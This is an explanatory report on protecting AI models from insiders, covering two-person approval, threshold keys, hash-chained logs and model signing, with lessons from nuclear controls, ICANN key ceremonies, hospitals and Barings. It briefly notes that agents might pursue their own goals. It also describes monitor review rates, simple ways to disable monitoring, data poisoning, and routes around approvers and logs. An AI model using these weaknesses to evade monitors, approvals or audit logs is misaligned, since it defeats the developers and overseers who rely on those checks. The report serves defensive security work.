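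Pistillo and colleagues worry about agents that pursue their own goals, but the same figures matter for human insiders. One person with enough agents could prepare data, change training code and run experiments that would once have taken a team. Any member of that team might have asked a question, refused to help or remembered the change later. In the earlier example, replacing eight of the ten people who knew the secret with agents would cut the chance of exposure within a year from 40% to about 10%.

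An insider who uses AI agents still needs access, because an agent with only its user's permissions can't change a dataset that the user can't change. The danger is greatest when one person's agents can work on the data, the training code and the tests.

Fewer people also see what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts of agents' work, or roughly 100,000 a week. Staff review about 50 of those, which is roughly one in every one or two million transcripts overall. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's monitors escalate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions for review.

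These figures describe safety reviews, so they don't show how much code engineers read before accepting it. But Pistillo and colleagues also quote a company's report that teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand". People still decide whether to release a model, but they rely on tests that agents increasingly run and summarise. Whoever instructs those agents can influence what the decision-makers see.

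Agents could also make an insider easier to catch. Unlike private conversations between employees, their work leaves transcripts, and automated monitors can read far more transcripts than any manager could. An agent might also refuse a suspicious request. Whether these advantages outweigh the loss of human witnesses depends largely on who can change or switch off the monitors, and Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to disable monitoring.

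Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers behind the monitors catch problems. They suggest planting known flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests airport screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens.

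## How access limits and two-person approval work

A developer can limit how many people have the power to change or delete a model, and can require those people to get a colleague's approval before they use it. Security specialists developed rules for both long before large AI models existed. NIST, the US government's standards institute, sets out many of them in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for information systems. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard as a supplement to that catalogue, and NIST is preparing its own supplements for AI systems, which will cover training data and weights.

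### Fewer accounts, for less time

Least privilege is the rule that each person gets only the access their task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. NIST applies the rule to software too. A program or AI agent that only has to read a dataset should therefore run under an account that can't edit it.

RAND notes that most uses of a model's weights don't require free access to read all of them, so a company can put the weights file behind an interface that returns the model's answers but not the file. RAND was concerned with theft, but staff who can reach the weights only through such an interface can't overwrite them either.

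People tend to collect permissions as they move between projects and rarely ask to have them removed. The General Services Administration advises agencies to review privileged access at least every 30 days and to compare the permissions people hold with the ones they use. It also advises removing access within 24 hours when someone leaves or changes jobs. A day would be too slow after a hostile dismissal like the one at Opexus, where the deletions began within minutes of the firing.

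The General Services Administration also recommends temporary access where possible, which means granting a permission when someone needs it and withdrawing it afterwards. An engineer who edits a dataset for two hours a week would then have write access for about 1% of the week. This protects very well against a thief who steals the engineer's password on a random evening. It does less to stop the engineer, who can request access and give a plausible reason, although the request leaves a record of when they asked and the reason they gave.

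### Dividing the work

Under separation of duties, different people might prepare the data, run the training and test the result. NIST adds that the people who manage access should not also manage the audit records, since someone who did both could grant themselves a permission, use it and erase the evidence.

Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing work on the filters that remove poisoned training data among separate teams. One team could write the filter for spam and another the filter for hidden messages, so that no insider would know how to get past all of them. They admit that teams that can't see each other's work are slower and may build worse filters, and that the few people who do know the whole system become more powerful.

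Dividing the work doesn't protect any single step from the person who performs it. The employee who prepares the data can still alter it alone, and the one who runs the training may have no reason to check the data.

### NIST's wording on dual authorisation

The two-person rule, which NIST calls dual authorisation, requires a second authorised person to approve an action before it takes effect. Two controls in NIST's catalogue are especially relevant to AI models.

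AC-3(2) calls for dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that each organisation specifies. NIST explains that dual authorization mechanisms "require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute". An AI developer could specify deleting weights or replacing the model that users reach.

CM-5(4) requires dual authorisation for "implementing changes to" whichever system components and system-level information the organisation names. NIST wants two people with the skills to judge whether a proposed change correctly carries out one that the organisation has already approved, and both are accountable for the change. This is more demanding than AC-3(2), under which the second person apparently needs authority but not expertise. A change could still pass this check and be harmful if the harm was in the plan the organisation approved.

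Because each organisation chooses which commands need two approvers, a company could truthfully say that it enforces dual authorisation while applying it to only one unimportant command. A customer or regulator would need to see the list of commands to judge the claim. NIST also suggests rotating the people who approve, to make collusion harder.

### Changing the post-training data

Suppose a model keeps refusing to answer harmless questions about medicines, and an engineer wants to fix this by adding 200 example conversations to its post-training data. The engineer can read the official dataset but can't write to it, so they prepare the change in a separate copy. Their request explains the purpose of the change and identifies where the conversations came from, including any model that wrote them.

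The approval system then compares the two versions itself. If it relied on the engineer's description, the engineer could add the 200 conversations and edit 50 old ones without disclosing the edits. The system also picks the approver from a list of people who know this kind of data and had no part in preparing the change.

The approver has to see every addition, removal and edit in the form the model will receive, because processing code can alter the data after someone has read it. The Hugging Face bug deleted the system messages this way, and a colleague who had checked only the original conversations would have missed it. Results from small trial runs with and without the new examples would also help.

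Reviewing a change to a dataset is far more practical than reviewing the whole dataset. Hugging Face's first post-training mixture for SmolLM3 held 76 million tokens, or roughly 57 million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take about two years of full-time work. If a change involved 200 conversations of the same average length, reading them would take about eight hours. That is still a long time, and an approver with other work to do might read only 20 before approving the change.

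An approver can read every word of a training dataset and still miss a problem. Banerjee and Aarne discuss subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait writes harmless-looking text unrelated to the trait, and a second model picks up the trait by training on that text. This works only if both models come from the same base model. The approver may therefore learn more from the record of which model wrote the data than from the data itself. Banerjee and Aarne also cite poisoned datasets that got past defences even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

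If the approver agrees, the system writes the new version to storage. Neither person ever has write access, and the training program will not load a dataset that lacks an approval. A wait of a day or two before the change takes effect gives other people who use the dataset time to notice a problem. This wait causes little disruption if the next training run is a week away. Until that run begins, anyone who spots a fault can have the change withdrawn without retraining the model.

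### Deleting a model permanently

A storage administrator might ask to delete a retired model because nobody has opened it for two years. The request must list every copy that would be deleted, including backups, and any encryption keys that would be deleted with them.

The approver should come from outside the storage team and know the company's legal duties and its promises to preserve old models. NIST's separate control for backups, CP-9(7), requires two qualified people to carry out any deletion, and both must be able to judge whether it follows the organisation's policies. To judge that, the approver needs to know which model the files contain, whether a court or an investigator has asked the company to keep them, and which copies would remain. If the administrator says another copy is stored in a different building, the approver should see evidence that somebody has recently restored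 the model from it.

Once two people approve a deletion, the system makes the model's files unavailable, blocks further changes to them and waits, say, 30 days before deleting them. It alerts the people who trained the model, those who have used it, and the security and legal teams. Any one of these people can pause the deletion.

If ten people get the alert and each has a 20% chance of reading it and realising that something is wrong, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them does (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The chance is lower if they are likely to ignore it for the same reason, such as an email filter or a belief that someone else will deal with it. A hostile employee could use the right to object to block a lawful deletion indefinitely, so the legal team should decide on any pause by a fixed date.

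A request to shorten the wait should also need two people, and should itself take effect only after 30 days.

When the period ends, the system checks for objections, asks both people to confirm, and deletes the copies. Both people then check that the copies are gone. One reason NIST gives for having two people wipe storage media is that it guards against mistakes and false claims that the job was done. A company under a court order to destroy a model may need the second person as a witness.

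### Why approval must attach to the exact file

If an approval refers only to a file name or a request number, someone could change the file's contents after the approver reads it but before the system applies it.

The solution is to approve the file's hash. The system hashes the version the approver sees, stores that hash with the approval, hashes the file again just before applying the change, and stops if the two hashes differ. NIST's control AU-10(4) similarly requires organisations to check, at the point of release, that the information hasn't changed since it was reviewed. NIST suggests cryptographic checksums, such as hashes, as one way to do this.

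The hash also has to cover everything the approved file refers to. Suppose an engineer gets approval for a settings file that tells the training program to load "the latest version" of a dataset. The dataset can then change without changing the settings file or its hash. A safer request lists the hash of each dataset, code file, software library and starting checkpoint, and the approver approves the hash of the whole list.

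The hash must also come from the version people will use. A reviewer who approved the public repository of xz Utils would have approved something different from what users installed. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since the review, so it will still match if a careless reviewer approved a poisoned dataset.

### Who controls the approval system

Someone has to maintain the software that enforces these controls. An administrator who can add approvers, reset a colleague's password or lower the required number of approvals from two to one can act alone without the software blocking them, even if policy requires a second person.

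Changes to the approval system need the same two-person approval as changes to the model. NIST describes a strict form of access control in which people with access to information cannot pass their privileges to others or change the access rules.

The storage also has to reject any change that doesn't go through the approval system. Otherwise, an engineer who can log in to the storage directly can skip approval. In May 2025, someone bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's prompt.

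One employee could use two accounts to approve their own request, so companies should tie each approver's account to a physical security key. An AI agent that takes instructions from the requester shouldn't count as the second approver.

A master account or physical machine ultimately controls everything else, and no software rule can restrict whoever controls it. The company can split the master account's key among several people. To protect the machines, *Security Architecture Overview*, which describes the design behind the SL5 standard, requires two people to be present in areas that hold protected information, even if both have passed the strictest vetting.

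### Keys that need three people out of five

A threshold key is split among *n* holders so that any *k* of them can use it together, but fewer cannot. Secret sharing splits a model's encryption key this way, and a related technique is used for approvals. The storage system deletes a model only if the command carries a valid digital signature, a code that nobody can produce without the secret key. Each holder computes part of the signature with their own share of the key, and software combines the parts. The complete key never has to exist on any one machine, so nobody has a chance to copy it.

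Suppose five people hold shares and the threshold is three. Any of the ten possible groups of three can approve a deletion, but no pair can. Approval is also still possible when one or two holders are on holiday or ill. If each holder is unreachable 10% of the time, at least three of the five are available 99% of the time. If the company required all five, it could act only 59% of the time.

If one of the five holders dies or loses their share, any three of the other four can still act. After a second loss, the remaining three must all agree, so any one of them can block everything. A third loss makes the key unusable, and if it encrypted the weights, they are permanently lost. If the key was for approvals, nobody can approve anything until someone resets the system. Splitting the key among five holders gives little protection if one administrator can do that reset alone.

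A company should therefore replace a key share the first time one is lost. It also has to deal with employees who leave with their shares, since three of them could otherwise approve a deletion together. The safest course is to create a new key, give out new shares and stop accepting the old key.

### How much each safeguard reduces the risk

The figures in this example are illustrative, as nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 200 people can each alter a model alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of abusing that power in a given year. The chance of at least one abuse that year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If every change needs a second person's approval, and that person approves 30% of harmful requests, each person's chance of succeeding falls from 0.1% to 0.03%.

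| Arrangement | Chance of at least one successful abuse in a year |
|---|---|
| 200 people can act alone | 18% |
| 20 people can act alone | 2% |
| 200 people, with an approver who waves through 30% of harmful requests | 5.8% |
| 200 people, with an approver who waves through 1% | 0.2% |

In this example, limiting access to 20 people helps more than adding an inattentive approver, but adding a careful approver helps about ten times as much as limiting access. Combining the 20-person limit with the inattentive approver reduces the risk to 0.6%.

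These results assume that each abuser tries only once. If someone can submit a harmful request five times and each attempt has an independent 30% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 83%. The yearly risk for 200 people then rises from 5.8% to about 15%, almost as high as with no approver. The system should send a resubmitted request back to whoever rejected it, with the earlier version attached, and alert the security team to repeated attempts.

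The calculation also assumes that the requester can't choose the approver. A figure of 30% could mean that all approvers are equally careless, or that three in ten accept everything and the other seven catch everything. In the second case, a requester who knows which approvers are careless and can pick one will succeed every time, and the risk returns to 18%. Assigning approvers at random only partly prevents this, because the requester can still choose when to submit the request. Any approver may pay less attention at three in the morning or an hour before a release.

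Independence is the hardest of the assumptions to meet. Two friends may trust each other too much to check, and two people with the same manager may both do as the manager says. Both approvers may also rely on the same AI model to summarise the change. Two approvers could also collude. If 200 people each have the same 0.1% chance of turning hostile in a given year, the chance that two or more do so in the same year is about 1.7%. They would still have to find each other and get the system to pair them, so the chance that they succeed is much lower. But a foreign intelligence service that recruits one employee may well try to recruit a second.

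The calculation leaves out anyone who can bypass the approver. If five administrators can switch off the approval rule, and each has the same 0.1% chance of abuse, they add about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly risk. That is more than twice the risk from all 200 ordinary users with a careful approver, so the company would reduce its risk more by controlling those five than by making its approvers even more careful.

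A company can measure how often its approvers accept changes they should question by planting harmless test changes that look suspicious and counting how many they approve. Approvers would have to catch about 300 in a row before the company could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of changes like the ones it planted.

### Slower research

Approval takes time, and AI researchers make changes constantly. If 50 engineers each make four changes a day and each review takes 20 minutes, reviews take about 67 hours a day, which would occupy more than eight full-time reviewers. Under that pressure, people start approving changes without reading them, which moves the company from the bottom row of the table towards the row above it. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of the measures they recommend, including approval by several people for new data, updated filters and released models, impose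 "significant productivity taxes" that keep companies from adopting them.

Two-person approval would work better if far fewer changes required it. A researcher who tries an idea on a small model, with a private copy of the data, can't harm anyone else's work and needs no permission. Approval becomes necessary when the data or code is about to be used to train a model that the company will release or rely on. Approvers would also have time to read the requests if they were fewer and smaller.

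A weakness of this approach is that research code and data tend to move into the main project once they work. Someone then has to review months of unreviewed work at once, probably with a deadline approaching.

### Emergency access

Sometimes there is no time to find a second person. A model might start giving out dangerous instructions late at night, while the only approver is on a plane. Where public or environmental safety may need an immediate response, NIST tells organisations to consider this risk before they require dual authorisation. It also provides for an "audited override", which lets people in certain roles bypass the access controls under conditions set in advance and leaves a record.

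An insider could also misuse this privileged emergency access, so it helps to limit what it allows. Most emergencies call for actions that staff can reverse. One person could be allowed to take a model out of service or return to the last approved version, but not to install a new version or delete anything. After the May 2025 incident, for instance, xAI restored Grok's earlier prompt. Returning to a version that colleagues have already approved needs no new review.

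The system should alert several people as soon as anyone uses emergency access, withdraw that access after about an hour, and require someone other than the user to review the incident the next day. NIST distinguishes emergency accounts, which organisations set up for a crisis and then disable, from accounts of last resort, which stay available permanently. Accounts of last resort need closer monitoring because people may forget they exist.

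An employee could also cause an emergency, or falsely claim one, to use the override. If staff use it every week because normal approval is too slow, it has become the normal route. A company can detect this by counting how often people use the override.

### Small teams with no second expert

A lone maintainer has no second person to approve changes, and even a large company may have only one person who fully understands some piece of training code. A less expert colleague can still check, for example, whether a change affects only the files it is supposed to and whether the tests pass, but will probably miss a subtle backdoor. Their approval may then give both people too much confidence that the change is safe.

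Bringing in a second person creates a new risk, because that person becomes an insider. In the xz Utils case, the second maintainer was the attacker. Least privilege partly addresses this risk by letting the newcomer approve or reject the maintainer's changes but not make or release any. A hostile newcomer could then obstruct the project but could not add a backdoor alone.

If Lasse Collin had let Jia Tan only approve changes, he would have had to keep doing the work he had no time for. If he had let Jia Tan write the changes and only approved them himself, he might well have done so without checking them carefully. Small projects could instead review each other's releases, or publish each new version a week before users' software installs it automatically. The delay gives outsiders time to inspect the new version, but it also holds up urgent security fixes, so the project would also need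 some form of emergency access.

### Executives who can dismiss the approver

A two-person rule depends on the second person being free to refuse, even when the request comes from the chief executive. A company can protect that freedom by having approvers report to a board committee or someone else outside the chief executive's line of command. The board could also require its own consent before anyone dismisses an approver, and the system could freeze requests pending with that approver until the board has reviewed them. These protections depend on the board's independence, and a founder who controls most of the shareholder votes may be able to replace the directors.

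A threshold key can put some of the power outside the company. If the chief executive's subordinates hold two of the five shares, a board member holds one and two outside organisations hold one each, the executive can't gather the required three without persuading someone independent. The outside holders don't need access to the weights, so they add little risk of theft. But they might be slow to respond, and a company may hesitate to let an outsider block an important release. The company could reserve this arrangement for rare, irreversible actions such as deleting a model.

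Access limits and two-person approval do not stop an executive who owns the machines from ordering staff to build a new system without the two-person rule. But carrying out that order would take more people than a quiet request to one engineer, and each of them would know that the company was removing a safeguard.

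## How two-person rules have worked in other fields

Little published evidence shows how well second approvers work at AI companies. Nuclear forces, hospitals and the operators of the internet's address system have relied on them for much longer, but only hospitals have compared error rates with and without a second person.

### Nuclear weapons

The two-person rule is older than nuclear weapons, though many people associate it with two officers turning keys in a missile silo. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, traces it to banking. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised companies that rented out safe deposit boxes never to keep a customer's key, and to have two people present whenever they opened or closed the vault. The committee was mainly worried about lawsuits from customers who claimed something had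 gone missing.

The earliest nuclear document Pedersen found is a June 1962 memorandum from President Kennedy about permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without the right code. The first of four purposes Kennedy's science adviser listed for them was to guard against "an individual psychotic". When crews changed the code on some of these locks, one person entered half of it and another entered the rest, so neither knew the whole code.

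The US Air Force bans anyone from being alone in certain areas around nuclear weapons. The two people present must both have passed a reliability check and know the task well enough to notice quickly if the other does something wrong or unlawful, so an honest guard who knows nothing about warheads would not count as the second person. An earlier report, from 1979, also called for two people, but Pedersen did not find a requirement in it that both understand the work.

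As of 1987, submarine missiles had no permissive action links, because a launch already required so many of the crew. Two teams of officers had to verify the launch order. The commanding officer could not be on either team, a kind of restriction that few companies place on their chief executive.

Pedersen records no lapses in the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but armed forces have good reasons to keep lapses secret, and checks on nuclear weapons are known to have failed. In August 2007, US airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without realising that the missiles carried nuclear warheads. The flight was one of a series moving old missiles to Louisiana, normally without warheads. Several people should have inspected the missiles, but nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

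The deliberate breaches in Pedersen's history mostly involve valuables. In 1855 a railway company sent gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and kept the keys in different towns. The thieves copied one key with an employee's help and the other after finding it in an unlocked cupboard. In 1983 an employee of the security firm Brink's-Mat told robbers which two guards could open a vault together, and the robbers threatened both guards until they opened it. A two-person rule doesn't help much if an insider can identify both people and an accomplice can coerce them.

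### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other. A security extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, so software can check that nobody has altered the answer in transit. These signatures form a chain that leads back to a single root key. Anyone who misused that key could make false answers look genuine.

CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains how two organisations share the work. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, operates the root key, and the company Verisign operates the key that signs the everyday records. Because the root key signs only other keys, it is needed only about four times a year, at events called key ceremonies.

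ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people to access and use the key. No one may hold more than one role.

| Role | People needed | What they control or do |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | 1 | Runs the ceremony and enters the safe room with the witness |
| Internal Witness | 1 | Enters with the administrator and confirms that everyone follows the procedure |
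| Controller of the equipment safe | 1 of 2 | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the signing devices |
| Controller of the credentials safe | 1 of 2 | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the officers' deposit boxes |
| Crypto Officers | 3 of 7 | Hold keys to the boxes, which contain the smartcards that activate a device |

The Crypto Officers come from the wider internet community and have no ties to ICANN or Verisign. According to the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, no contract requires them to take part. They can refuse to attend if they object to what they are asked to do.

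ICANN calculates that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million, even if 5% of the people in these roles are dishonest. A rough check supports this. With two people available for each of the first four roles, the chance that at least one person in a pair is dishonest is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). The chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%. Multiplying the chances for the four pairs and the officers gives about one in three million.

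That result assumes that people become dishonest independently. If ICANN's managers could pressure everyone in the first four roles, only the officers could stop them, and the chance would rise to about one in 270. The 5% figure also depends on vetting. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) requires background checks at least every five years and warns that neglecting them "will jeopardize multi-person control".

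Participants follow a script that staff prepare in advance, and don't have to judge whether signing the keys is a good idea. They check that the hash of the file in front of them matches the hash of the one Verisign sent, for example by having a Verisign representative they know read the hash aloud over a loudspeaker.

Outsiders can check much of this afterwards. IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, along with reports from independent auditors, according to *DNSSEC Information*. It also broadcasts ceremonies live, and its page for *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, held in February 2025, has a recording and separate audit footage. Filming makes collusion among seven people harder to hide, though it can't prevent it.

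The known problems have mostly been with getting access to the key. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) records that staff found a faulty lock on one of the safes the day before a ceremony in February 2020. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, which took two days instead of a few hours, according to a participant's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The ceremony was held three days late. The repair also showed that someone with a drill and enough time can get into the safe without the combination, though doing so unnoticed would be hard.

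The next ceremony, in April 2020, weakened the rule. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that, because of the pandemic, four outside representatives sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them. The staff therefore held the keys that outsiders normally keep so that staff cannot act alone. ICANN's board approved the plan, and the ceremony covered nine months instead of three because nobody knew when a normal one would be possible, according to The Register (2020). There is no public evidence that anyone misused the key, but the episode shows that even a very strict rule may have to be relaxed in an emergency.

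### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check some high-risk medicines before a patient gets them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse might say "this should be five millilitres", and the second agrees. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, points out that hospitals use both kinds, so a signed form doesn't prove that the second nurse checked the dose independently. Nurses also skip checks because they are interrupted, have heavy workloads, or can't find a free colleague.

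*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which there were 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. The second check reduced errors by 29%, preventing about one error for every 1,160 medicines. If each second check took two minutes, preventing one error would take about 39 hours of nursing time. The researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

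*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found a similar effect. It reports that 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions had missed doses, and puts the reduction in risk at 30%. If approvers at an AI company did no better, they would let through about 70% of harmful changes, compared with 30% for the inattentive approver in the earlier example.

Other comparisons are less encouraging, but weaker. When an Australian hospital switched from two nurses to one for medicines such as insulin and chemotherapy drugs, staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year, according to *Medication safety in acute care in Australia*. With so few errors, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even if the switch had raised the expected number of errors from 5 to 7.5, there would have been about a 13% chance of four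 or fewer. The count also came from incident reports, which omit errors that nobody noticed.

*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units that care for newborns. Of the units where a second person checked the preparation of every medicine, 27% reported at least five errors a year, compared with 38% of units with no such check and 69% of units that checked only high-risk medicines. Checking some medicines is unlikely to be worse than checking none. Units that have had many errors may introduce checks because of them, or careful units may report more of their mistakes. We can't tell from a survey whether these explanations or a real effect of checking account for the differences.

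Systematic reviews have not settled whether double-checking reduces medication errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites one that found insufficient evidence that it does, partly because most comparisons had not established whether the checks were independent. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. The more cautious conclusion seems right, since a study that mixes independent checks with cursory ones can't show what an independent check would achieve.

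A second person can also make the first one less careful. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists diffusion of responsibility, in which each nurse may rely on the other to catch a mistake, among the objections to double-checking. An approver as busy as a nurse might do even worse against sabotage, because an insider, unlike a nurse who makes a mistake, would be trying to deceive their colleague.

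### The collapse of Barings

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore, lost more than £800 million in unauthorised trading. The Board of Banking Supervision, which advised the Bank of England, published its report on the collapse that July. Leeson ran both trading and the back office, which records and settles trades, so he could hide his losses in an account numbered 88888. The bank's internal auditors had warned about this in 1994, but he kept both roles.

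Leeson still needed other people's cooperation. The exchange demanded cash as security for his trades, and most of it had to come from London. Staff there sent hundreds of millions of pounds without establishing which trades the money was for. When outside auditors asked about a gap of roughly £50 million in the accounts, Leeson gave them forged letters, some of which he had faxed from his home. Those pages had "From Nick & Lisa" (Lisa was his wife) printed at the top, but the auditors accepted his explanation.

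The people in London and the auditors had the authority to refuse, but they relied on information from the man they were supposed to be checking, much as the second nurse does in a primed check. His reported profits also gave his managers a reason not to ask difficult questions.

### When a second person helps

The nuclear rules and the key ceremonies have several features that Barings and a busy hospital ward lacked. The most sensitive actions are rare, so people can give them their full attention. People have a clear standard, such as a script or a matching hash, for judging whether an action was done correctly. The second person can check against that standard independently and refuse to go on.

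Nurses can check a dose against the prescription, but they do it so often that the task becomes routine. The 2007 missile flight suggests that checks on nuclear weapons can become routine too, once people have moved enough harmless missiles.

However, this pattern comes from only a handful of cases, and no one has measured the effect of the two-person rule itself. For example, no one has put the root key under one person's control for a few years as a comparison. Nuclear forces and ICANN also vet their people and lock up their equipment, so requiring a second person may be only part of the reason for the pattern. It is also possible that hardly anyone has tried to defeat these rules.

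### Frequent changes in AI training

Changes to AI training lack most of these features. An approver who reviews 20 changes a day is in much the same position as a nurse on a busy ward, but has no equivalent of a prescription to check them against. Engineers often make a change to find out what it will do. An approver can confirm that a file contains 200 new conversations about medicines, but not what a model will learn from them.

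One way to make a check independent is to have both people do the work. Pedersen describes ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"), an experimental system in which two administrators had to make the same change separately before it took effect. When the researchers asked users to plant backdoors, each user chose a different method or place, so no two changes matched and the system caught them all. This works for a task with one correct result, such as giving a colleague access to a folder. It would not work for writing training data, because two honest engineers who each wrote 200 conversations would never produce the same ones.

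The engineer and the approver could still divide the testing. If the approver chooses and runs tests on a small trial model before seeing the engineer's results, the approver is less likely to accept the engineer's interpretation. This is slower, and it would catch only problems the approver thought to test for.

Biological laboratories may be a closer comparison than missile silos, because their staff, like AI researchers, do open-ended research. According to Pedersen, a US defence advisory group reported in 2009 that scientists found the two-person rule onerous and costly, and that it put a second person in physical danger. The group also warned that the rule treated everyone as a suspect. A national advisory board on biosecurity repeatedly declined to make the rule compulsory. But trusting staff also carries risks. In 2009, a researcher left a Canadian high-security laboratory with 22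 vials of research material, and its managers didn't notice for nearly four months. A second person in an AI lab would face no risk of infection, but researchers may well object to the delay and the suspicion.

A few steps in AI training resemble a key ceremony. A developer might start its largest training run or put a new flagship model on its servers only a few times a year. Several people could meet for each of these steps, follow a script and compare the hash of the weights with the hash of the version that testers approved. This check would not catch a backdoor that the testers had missed.

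### Rare and permanent deletions

A two-person rule suits permanent deletion much better. Retiring the last copy of a released model is rare, and the approver can check exactly which files would be deleted. To make the check independent, the approver should use the company's inventory to find the model's copies before seeing the administrator's list.

ICANN already does something similar when it replaces the root key. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), staff keep the old key for 30 days and then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. Everyone expects an old key to be destroyed, but someone has to decide whether an old model might still be useful or whether the company has promised to keep it. If the script is wrong, two people can follow it perfectly and still delete a model that should have been kept.

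Engineers regularly delete intermediate checkpoints during training to free up storage, and requiring two people each time would soon make approval as routine as it is on a hospital ward. A developer could instead list, before each run, the checkpoints it will keep permanently and require a second person's approval only for deleting those. An insider might then try to get an important checkpoint left off the list, so changes to the list need approval too.

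## How logs, signatures and stored checkpoints expose a change

Two-person approval fails if an insider bypasses it or deceives the approver. Logs, signatures and saved checkpoints, which all rely on hashes, can help colleagues discover afterwards that a file changed, and often when and through whose account.

### What a signature adds to a hash

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte hash of any file, whether the file holds one sentence or two terabytes of weights. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical.

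But a hash doesn't show who produced the file. An insider who can replace a model and edit the hash listed beside it can make the two match. A digital signature makes this harder. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone can then use the signer's public key to check that the signature belongs to that file and that signer. The insider would need the signing key as well as access to the storage, so the company should give those to different people.

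### A log of four entries

Suppose a company logs every change to a dataset, and each entry includes the hash of the one before. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a three-digit substitute. To get an entry's hash, the company multiplies the previous entry's hash by 7, adds the number of conversations changed, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, it uses zero as the previous hash.

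| Entry | Recorded change | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana adds 200 conversations | 000 | 200 |
| 2 | Ben removes 50 | 200 | 450 |
| 3 | Ana adds 120 | 450 | 270 |
| 4 | Chloe removes 30 | 270 | 920 |

Ben later wants to hide most of what he removed, so he changes the 50 in entry 2 to 5. The hash of entry 2 is now 405 (7 × 200 + 5 = 1,405), but entry 3 still contains 450, and anyone who recalculates the hashes will see the mismatch. If Ben corrects entry 3, its hash becomes 955, which doesn't match the 270 in entry 4. He has to rewrite every later entry, and the log then ends in 715 instead of 920.

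The three-digit hash is far too weak for real use because Ben could change 50 to 1,050 and still get 450. With SHA-256, he would have no realistic chance of finding such a substitute.

But a strong hash doesn't stop Ben if he can rewrite the whole log. He can recalculate all the later entries in a fraction of a second, and the result will be consistent. Only someone who wrote down 920 beforehand, and kept it where Ben can't change it, will know that the log is different. That one number is enough to detect a change to any of the four entries, but finding out which ones Ben edited requires an earlier copy of the log.

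The more often outsiders receive the latest hash, the less time Ben has to tamper with the log. If the company sends it to an auditor at midnight, he can rewrite or remove the day's entries until then. A chain of hashes also can't reveal a change that nobody recorded, so the storage system should write each entry automatically when it makes the change.

### Write-once storage and published logs

Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage for training data. It accepts new files but prevents old ones from being overwritten, so it also suits logs. An insider could still put a false entry in the log, destroy the drive, or disconnect it from the systems that send it entries. If a log normally gets an entry every minute, a two-hour gap is a warning sign.

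Publishing the log lets outsiders keep copies that no employee can reach. A company that wants to keep its work private can publish only the hashes. Large public logs usually arrange these in a tree, hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single hash covers everything. To prove that one entry is in a log of a million, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes, because halving a million 20 times leaves about one. A dishonest operator might show different versions of the log to different people, so readers need to compare the final hashes they received.

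### Signing a model's files

A released model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. If each file had its own signature, an insider could combine the current weights with an outdated settings file and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed list of all the files and their hashes. To check a model, software verifies the list's signature, hashes the files on disk and rejects the model if any hash differs from the one listed.

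In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a stable version of its free tool for signing models (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The tool works with models of any size or format. The chip company NVIDIA has used the same standard since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its public catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

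NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it. The signature lets customers detect later changes to the files, but it would still be valid if an employee had altered them the day before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. It therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at release.

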